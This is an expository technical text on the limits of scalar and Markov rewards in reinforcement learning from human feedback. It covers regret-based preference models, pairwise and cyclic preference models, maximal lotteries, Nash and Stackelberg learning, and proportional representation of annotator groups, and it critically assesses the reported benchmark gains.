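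The client's preferences violate the new axiom because she prefers meat at dinner after a fish lunch and fish after a meat lunch. Critics who object to the reward hypothesis for other reasons have to reject other axioms.

| Objection | Axiom to reject | Does it help if reward can depend on history? |
|---|---|---|
| Some outcomes can't be ranked | Completeness | No |
| One value has absolute priority | Continuity | No |
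| Average harm must stay below a limit | Independence and continuity | No |
| The value of a step depends on earlier steps | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |

Letting rewards depend on history doesn't answer the first three objections, because maximising an expected sum of such rewards still means maximising expected utility. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the objection about completeness, noting that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals with incomparable values.

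Limiting an average can lead to strange preferences. Suppose a bold answer scores 10 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, a careful answer scores 4 and 0, and a refusal scores 0 and 1. A developer wants to maximize average helpfulness without letting average safety fall below zero. She prefers always giving careful answers to always giving bold ones, which would break the limit. But if the system refuses half the time, she prefers bold answers to careful ones for the other half, because average safety is then zero and average helpfulness is 5 instead of 2. This reversal violates independence. It also means the system can be reckless with some users if it refuses others, which is a reason to limit harm in each case and not on average.

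Critics also cite evidence that people choose irrationally. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from her behaviour in pursuing them. This distinction defends the hypothesis but doesn't help developers, who have to infer annotators' goals from their choices.

### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied when a Markov reward ranks all policies correctly for three kinds of task. They considered the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also compare imperfect ones. A Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if it depends only on the current state.

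Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out giving one objective strict priority, maximising whichever objective has the lowest average, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between an action that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety and one that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety. To make the lower of its two average scores as high as possible, it should toss a coin, which gives an average of 5 on each objective. Under any single reward, the coin toss earns the average of what the two actions earn, so it can't earn more than both. Giving the agent memory doesn't help, because nothing has happened before the choice. Developers can use an algorithm designed for several objectives, but most such algorithms work with only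 one rule for combining the objectives.

Many people would prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this aversion to risk with a concave function of the return, such as the square root, which gives the certain return 2.24 and the gamble an average of 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. Taking the square root preserves the ranking but changes the returns in a different way, so no Markov reward can produce a return equal to the square root of the original.

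When the value of a sequence is the square root of its total payment, the value of each payment depends on what the agent has already earned. Going from 0 to 5 adds 2.24, while going from 5 to 10 adds only 0.93. Adding the running total to the state makes it possible to reward each step separately, because the reward can then be the increase in the square root. With discounting, the state must also include the number of steps taken. However, the agent then has to learn what to do in each situation for many different running totals.

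Memory does not fully solve the problem if developers penalise variance instead. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues say that this violates temporal γ-indifference and that a larger state overcomes it. A larger state makes this policy optimal, but a variance penalty also violates independence, so no reward can reproduce its full ranking of policies.

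**Keeping options open.** Tasks that Skalse and Abate call *modal* depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. Suppose a robot works in two houses, and in one of them the cellar door locks behind it. A Markov reward function gives the same reward for going through the door in both houses, but the task requires a penalty only where the door locks. A robot that has never tried the door can't tell from its history whether it locks.

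Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can express any modal task, meaning one that depends on what is possible, in a single known environment. No Markov reward can express such a task in all environments at once, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. For example, developers who want a robot to avoid places it can't return from could list all such places in a known house. Skalse and Abate object that relying on a known environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unfamiliar ones.

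### Combining people who discount differently

Two reasonable Markov rewards may not combine into a single Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. She judges each plan by adding its value for play to its value for work.

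| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow she faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so she plays every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

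The work and the play could equally belong to two annotators, each with a Markov reward of her own. Pitis proved that no way of combining such rewards meets all of these conditions:

- The individual and combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences.
- If everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the combined preference.
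- The method works for any individual preferences, whatever their discount factors, and ignores nobody.

Pitis's theorem, like Arrow's, needs a population with sufficiently varied preferences. The proof finds two plans that one person regards as equal and a second person does not. The combined preference between these plans then depends only on the second person's, so it must use her discount factor. Swapping their roles shows that it must also use the first person's factor, which is impossible if the factors differ.

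The conflict disappears if the weights depend on history. After each day, Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, so on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Always working is then worth 2.70 and playing for one more day is worth 2.68, so she keeps to her plan. The state needs only one extra number for each objective.

However, this lets the first day's priorities govern every later day. After ten days, play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work, even if she values a day off as much as ever. In a system that serves successive generations, the first generation would decide for the rest. Pitis suggests gradually forgetting old weights, which gives later preferences more influence but makes the plan less consistent over time. He also leaves open how to choose the discount factor for the combined reward.

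### Judging clips by outcomes or by decisions

Even an annotator with a Markov reward may not compare trajectories by adding up payments. Developers often show annotators short clips, or *segments*, and assume that they prefer the one with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare segments by *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment is

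$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward available from state $s$ onwards.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal four steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula with summed rewards would choose between them at random. But the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the agent lost 2 points moving away and will lose at least 2 more getting back to where it started. If the annotator follows the same formula with regret instead, she prefers the first clip 98% of the time.

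Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two accounts agree when actions have predictable results and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, but clips from the middle of a task, like those Christiano and colleagues used to train their reward model, usually don't.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 paper, examines what happens when annotators judge sequences by regret but developers assume they judge by total reward. With enough comparisons, the fitted reward for a step approaches minus its regret, up to a constant. If the constant is zero, the best steps earn 0 and all others earn less, so the best policy in that environment stays the same. But suppose the true reward is −1 for each step on the way to a goal. If someone moves the goal, the fitted reward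 still penalises steps away from the old location, whereas the true reward works wherever the goal is.

The constant can cause problems too. If all clips have the same length and stop before the task ends, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison. But it turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, so an agent that should hurry to the goal would learn to avoid it. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments, the regret model recovers a reward with the same best policies as the true one. The model based on summed rewards doesn't guarantee this when tasks can vary in length, when each segment is a single step, or when annotators make no mistakes.

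They also collected people's preferences in a grid-world game. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that fitted them better. The regret model assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions, which is easier in a simple game than in a long computer program. It also assumes that they ignore luck, and so would judge buying a lottery ticket to be a mistake even if the ticket won. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed with their delivery game that people can learn to judge by either decisions or results. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that assumes annotators also consider what is likely to follow a segment, but doesn't need all the assumptions of the regret model.

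## Preference models that do not give each response one score

A reward model scores each response by itself, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. A *pairwise preference model* takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that an annotator prefers the first. It can predict 60% for *a* over *b*, 80% for *b* over *c* and 70% for *c* over *a*, as in the earlier example that no reward function could fit.

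The simplest way to build such a model is to put both responses into a single text and train a language model to predict which one the annotator prefers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out two drawbacks in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. The prediction can change when the responses swap places, even if developers shuffle the order during training. The model also has to read every pair, so comparing 100 responses takes 4,950 readings, whereas a reward model needs 100.

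### Fishburn's representation

In 1982 Peter Fishburn gave a mathematical form for preferences that need not be transitive. It uses a function $\phi$ of two options, and a person finds $x$ at least as good as $y$ exactly when $\phi(x,y) \ge 0$. The function is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that $\phi(x,y) = -\phi(y,x)$, so swapping the options only flips the sign. For gambles $p$ and $q$, it averages over the possible pairs of outcomes:

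$$\phi(p,q) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,\phi(x,y).$$

Fishburn's form reduces to ordinary expected utility if $\phi(x,y) = u(x) - u(y)$ for some function $u$, as *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) explains. In general, it requires neither transitivity nor the independence axiom.

It can therefore represent the common answers to Allais's two choices. Let $\phi$ be 1 for \$1 million against nothing, 0.05 for \$5 million against \$1 million, and 1.2 for \$5 million against nothing. The certain million is then preferred in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Expected utility would require the last number to be 1.05, the sum of the other two. The extra 0.15 can represent the regret of getting nothing when the other gamble would have paid \$5 million. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) notes that Fishburn's theory coincides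 with regret theory when the gambles are independent.

### How two dimensions hold a cycle

Zhang and colleagues' *general preference model* builds skew-symmetry into a neural network. It reads each response once and gives it an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged in pairs. With a single pair, the embedding is an arrow $(v_1, v_2)$ on the plane, and the log-odds that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ are

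$$s(y,y') = v_1 v_2' - v_2 v_1' = |v|\,|v'|\sin\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the anticlockwise angle from the arrow for $y$ to the arrow for $y'$. A response beats every response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Arrows at 0°, 120° and 240° form a cycle, because each beats the next one round. If all three have length 0.895, every majority is two-thirds.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every arrow has the form $(r, 1)$, so the formula gives $r - r'$. These arrows all point into the upper half of the plane, so they can't go all the way around the origin, as a cycle would require.

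With more pairs of numbers, the model weights the score from each plane by an amount that depends on the prompt, then adds the weighted scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, the model can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of log-odds for a finite set of responses. The network still processes each response only once, and comparing two embeddings takes very little computation.

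The version they trained is more restricted because it forces every embedding to have length 1. With a single plane, it can match a cycle of three exactly only if each of the three log-odds is smaller than the sum of the other two. It can't match the example with 60%, 80% and 70%, whose log-odds are 0.41, 1.39 and 0.85, because 1.39 is larger than the sum of the other two. A second plane removes the restriction, because an embedding can then be shorter in one plane and longer in the other while its total length stays 1.

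To test the model, the researchers constructed four datasets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The general preference model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly in each dataset, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50% and 63%. A ranking can get two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so a reward function can reach 67% on such data, which is better than the random guessing to which the abstract likens any Bradley-Terry model. The experiment confirms that the new model can learn cycles, but the researchers put these cycles in the data themselves.

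### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A model that represents each response as an arrow in a plane cannot represent both a cycle and a response that beats everything in it. The cycle's arrows point in directions all the way round the plane, and each arrow beats only those on one side of it. Huang and colleagues prove that extra dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats everything in it.

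Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward to the skew-symmetric score:

$$s(y,y') = \underbrace{r(y) - r(y')}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{v^\top W v'}_{\text{cyclic}},$$

where $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. A large enough reward can put one response above all the others, whatever cycle they form.

For a finite set of responses, we can calculate this split by hand. Each response's reward is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part is what remains of each pair's log-odds after subtracting the difference in their rewards. In the example with 60%, 80% and 70%, the rewards are −0.15 for *a*, 0.33 for *b* and −0.18 for *c*. The remainder is 0.88 in favour of *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. The rewards put *b* first, but the cyclic part is large enough that *a* is still preferred to *b*.

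The trained model doesn't separate the two parts completely. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the embeddings average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found an average of (0.13, −0.51) in one trained model. With a nonzero average, some responses do better than others against the typical response in the cyclic part, so that part acts partly as a second reward.

On synthetic data with one dominant response and a three-way cycle, the hybrid model identified the dominant response faster than the general preference model and reached higher final accuracy. This result supports the theory, but the data were designed to match it.

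### What the benchmark gains measure

Both papers also report gains on standard tests. The table gives the best average accuracy for each kind of model.

| Test and base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | not tested here |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | not tested here |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
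| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Huang and colleagues. None of these gains can come from representing cycles in the test questions. The task in RewardBench is to pick the better of two responses, and in RewardBench 2 it is mostly to pick the best of four. A reward function that scored good answers above bad ones would get a perfect score on both.

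The new models differ from the Bradley-Terry baseline in other ways that could improve their results. They have more outputs, limit the size of some scores, and adjust their weights to the prompt. Both papers also tried several embedding sizes and reported the best result. Learning the preference cycles in the training data might still improve the ranking of other responses, but these comparisons can't separate that effect from the effects of the other differences. To separate them, researchers would need to give a scalar reward model the same extra parameters and limits.

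Huang and colleagues' tests show how much such details matter. The full hybrid model beat Bradley-Terry by 0.85 points on Llama. Removing the limit on embedding length from the larger hybrid model raised its accuracy by 0.58 points to 71.25%, higher than any full version.

Policies trained with the general preference model raise a different problem. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The next table shows results after the third round. Each cell gives the Bradley-Terry result first and the general preference model result second. The length-controlled rate estimates how often the policy would win if answer length gave no advantage.

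| Preference model and training method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1%, 45.6% | 40.0%, 36.1% | 2,136, 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2%, 48.3% | 42.2%, 37.7% | 2,151, 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9%, 41.6% | 42.6%, 39.5% | 1,948, 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6%, 41.5% | 40.4%, 39.0% | 1,969, 3,249 |

SPPO and GPO both train a policy against its own samples. The general preference model has the higher plain win rate every time, and Zhang and colleagues emphasise this result. But it also produces longer answers every time and scores lower on the length-controlled measure, so longer answers could explain the whole gain.

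The hybrid model of Huang and colleagues did better on this measure, with a length-controlled win rate of 44.75%. It also won 46.8% of comparisons on a harder set of prompts, against 40.9% for Bradley-Terry with SPPO. But the weights of the model's two parts changed during training. In round $t$, the transitive part, which is a scalar reward, had weight $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$, and the cyclic part had weight $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. The cyclic part therefore had a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. Because the best policy came from training mainly on the scalar part, its success is weak evidence that cycles matter.

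### Choosing a policy when nothing ranks first

A pairwise model doesn't identify a best response when preferences are cyclic, so developers also need a new training objective. One option is to maximise the average win rate against a fixed opponent, such as the starting policy. This average gives each response a single score again, so the cycle can affect training only if the opponent changes.

A *maximal lottery* is a random choice among responses that no other random choice beats in expected majority margin. The margin $M(y,y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $y'$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every lottery $q$,

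$$\sum_{y,y'} p(y)\,q(y')\,M(y,y') \ge 0.$$

The margin is skew-symmetric, so a maximal lottery is a best option under Fishburn's form with $\phi = M$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. If a response beats every other response by majority, the maximal lottery assigns it probability 1.

In the example, the margins are 0.2 for *a* over *b*, 0.6 for *b* over *c* and 0.4 for *c* over *a*. Let the lottery pick the three responses with probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$. If all three are positive, it must tie with each response:

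- Against *a*: $0.4\,p_c - 0.2\,p_b = 0$, so $p_b = 2p_c$.
- Against *b*: $0.2\,p_a - 0.6\,p_c = 0$, so $p_a = 3p_c$.
- Against *c*: $0.6\,p_b - 0.4\,p_a = 0$, which then holds automatically.

The probabilities add up to 1, so they are 1/2 for *a*, 1/3 for *b* and 1/6 for *c*. The Borda winner is *b*, which the Bradley-Terry fit ranks first, but always giving *a* would beat always giving *b* by 60 to 40. Most of *b*'s high Borda score comes from its large win over *c*, which the lottery rarely picks.

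These percentages add up to 210%, but the limit is 200% if every annotator follows a ranking, even one that changes. At least a tenth of the annotators would therefore need to have cyclic preferences. The maximal lottery can still be calculated, because it depends only on the pooled preference.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to policies. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

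$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

For one prompt and a finite list of responses, the solution is a maximal lottery, and Halpern and colleagues explain that developers can find it with a linear program. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so developers use *self-play*, in which they train the policy against its own outputs. In 2024 Gokul Swamy and colleagues developed a version that needs only one policy, because both sides of the game face the same problem.

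In practice each side also pays a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The solution then satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi)/\beta\big).$$

This is the formula for the best policy in reward-based training, with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. Win rates differ by at most 1, so the penalty can easily outweigh those differences. If the starting policy gives *a*, *b* and *c* equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the solution gives them about 37%, 44% and 20% of the time, so *b* is still the most common response. With $\beta = 0.01$, it gives them about 49%, 35% and 16% of the time, which is close to the maximal lottery.

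Nash learning also attains the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per annotator, whether or not preferences contain cycles.

### Letting a second response answer the first

Pásztor and colleagues propose *Stackelberg learning*, in which a Leader gives a response and a Follower receives that response before giving its own. The Follower is trained to give a response that annotators prefer to the Leader's, and the Leader is trained to make that difficult. Without penalties, neither needs to choose at random. The Follower can give the response that does best against the Leader's, and the Leader can give the response that does best against its strongest rival.

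Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses *a*, *b*, *c*, another 35% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and 25% rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Then 65% prefer *a* to *b*, 75% prefer *b* to *c*, and 60% prefer *c* to *a*. Against its strongest rival, *a* gets 40% of the votes, *b* gets 35%, and *c* gets 25%, so the Leader chooses *a* and the Follower responds with *c*.

If a user rejects *c* too, the Follower can answer it with *b*. With three equally large groups, every user therefore sees her favourite within three attempts, and 67% of users see it within two. Independent draws from the Nash policy would include a user's favourite 70% of the time in three attempts and 56% in two. The Follower can't aim for a particular user's favourite, though, because it has no information about why she rejected the earlier responses.

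In tests with a small Qwen model, a preference model fitted to human annotations rated the Leader's responses about level with those from Nash learning and preferred them to those from reward-based training 61% of the time. It preferred the Follower's responses to the Nash policy's 59% of the time and to the Leader's 60.5% of the time. But the Follower had a draft to improve and used an extra round of generation. The Nash policy gained nothing when given the same instruction to improve its own answer. This suggests that training a model to revise answers helps, though the benefit may have nothing to do with cycles.

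The larger test had mixed results. The starting model, with 8 billion parameters, had a length-controlled win rate of 8.8%, compared with 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. On a separate test of precise instruction following, the starting model scored 67.5% and the Leader 71.7%, but the Follower scored only 61.9%. A model trained from the same start with DPO had a win rate of 33.4% and an instruction-following score of 75.2%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Stackelberg objective either, because the two methods used different responses and feedback.

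### Giving each group its share

Nash learning does not protect minority preferences. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, a model trained without a regularization penalty always gives that response, just as it would under reward-based training. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each response's probability should reflect the share of annotators who rank it first.

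Pairwise data doesn't reveal those shares, but it limits them. Anyone who ranks $y$ first prefers it to every alternative, so the share who do so is at most

$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit. For the population above, the limits are 40%, 35% and 25%, which happen to be the true shares. The four methods, without penalties, give four different policies:

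| Method | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fitted to equal numbers of each comparison | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Population-proportional | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Nash learning gives *b* less often than *c*, although more annotators rank *b* first, because its probabilities depend on the margins and don't match the share of annotators who rank each response first.

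Proportionality lowers average approval. Using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, Kim and colleagues measured how often people preferred each policy's recommendation to a random film. They preferred it 77.8% of the time with reward-based training, 77.1% with Nash learning and 59.9% with the proportional method. However, the proportional method recommended every film at least 49% as often as people ranked it first, whereas the other two never recommended some people's favourites. Developers can adjust a parameter to balance proportionality against average approval.

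With language models, the results were less clear. On made-up questions about favourite colours, the trade-off was large, with win rates of 62% for the proportional method and 86% for DPO. On real instructions, where the groups wanted different styles, the win rates were 84.0% for the proportional method and 84.8% for DPO. The lowest ratio of probability to group share was 0.50 for the proportional method and 0.38 for DPO. Another language model classified the responses by group, and its errors may have made the comparison less accurate.

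The method also counts only first choices. This standard does not require giving any probability to a response that everyone ranks second, although that response might be the best compromise.

### What developers give up

**Scores for filtering and monitoring.** Developers can use a reward to discard responses below a threshold or to track a policy during training. With a pairwise model, they can use a win rate against a reference instead, but the choice of reference can reverse the ranking. In the example with 60%, 80% and 70%, *c* has the highest win rate against *a* and the lowest against *b*. The scalar part of the hybrid model could serve as a score, but that score would omit the cyclic part.

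A maximal lottery can give different answers to people who ask the same question. This may be welcome for bedtime stories, and Halpern and colleagues note that the lottery preserves disagreement instead of hiding it. It is harder to defend when the answers recommend different doses of a medicine. Pásztor and colleagues therefore present the Leader's fixed answer as an advantage, but when the largest groups are nearly equal in size, a few annotators can determine that answer.

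**Stable training.** Self-play can cycle. When the policy mostly gives *a*, *c* wins most often, so training moves towards *c*, then *b*, then *a* again. The convergence proofs for GPO and for Huang and colleagues' method cover the average of the policies from all rounds, not the last policy. To use that average exactly, developers would have to keep every round's model and pick one at random for each answer. Pásztor and colleagues have no guarantee for their final policies either. The drift penalty can help, and some newer methods have proofs, which rely on this penalty, that the last policy converges.

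A flexible pairwise model needs more comparison data than a reward model. When nobody has compared *a* with *c*, a reward model infers the result from comparisons of *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, though the inference is wrong if the preferences form a cycle. In a flexible pairwise model, those two results don't restrict the third. To learn a cycle, it needs comparisons of all three pairs or of very similar responses. During self-play, developers also need judgements of new pairs as the policy changes.

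**Protection against rare, severe failures.** Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, argue that Nash learning cannot distinguish a policy that wins on average but occasionally fails badly from one that never fails badly. They replace the average with measures that give more weight to bad results, and report better safety with no statistically significant loss in win rate. But if annotators record only which response they prefer, the data doesn't show how bad a losing response was.

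Near-duplicates cause less trouble for maximal lotteries than for Borda scores. Adding exact copies of *a* leaves the total probability of *a* and its copies unchanged, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can have a large effect. Suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer *x* to *y*, so the lottery always picks *x*. If someone then adds a copy of *y* with one comma corrected, which 50.1% prefer to *x* and most prefer to *y*, the lottery always picks the copy.

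Even an exact copy of a response changes the probabilities that the proportional method assigns. If *a* appears twice in the population with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, and annotators split evenly between the copies, each copy has a limit of 40%. Together the copies receive 57% of the probability, compared with 40% when *a* appears once.

### What pairwise models still assume

Pairwise models can also fit some preferences that contain no cycle but violate the Bradley-Terry formula, such as those of the annotator who picked at random when they could not decide between a candid and a gentle review.

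However, these models still can't distinguish being torn from being indifferent, because $\phi$ is zero in both cases. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that every skew-symmetric function implies complete preferences, so Fishburn's form still assumes completeness even though it drops transitivity. The paper also cites a 1974 result by Wayne Shafer that any continuous, complete preference can be represented by such a function.

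A preference model that takes only two responses as input also cannot represent the effect of a third. If seeing a third answer changes which of the other two an annotator prefers, the model averages her judgements from before and after. It also averages over hidden context, such as whether the person asking about a medicine is a doctor or a patient, so the policy still has to determine which they are.
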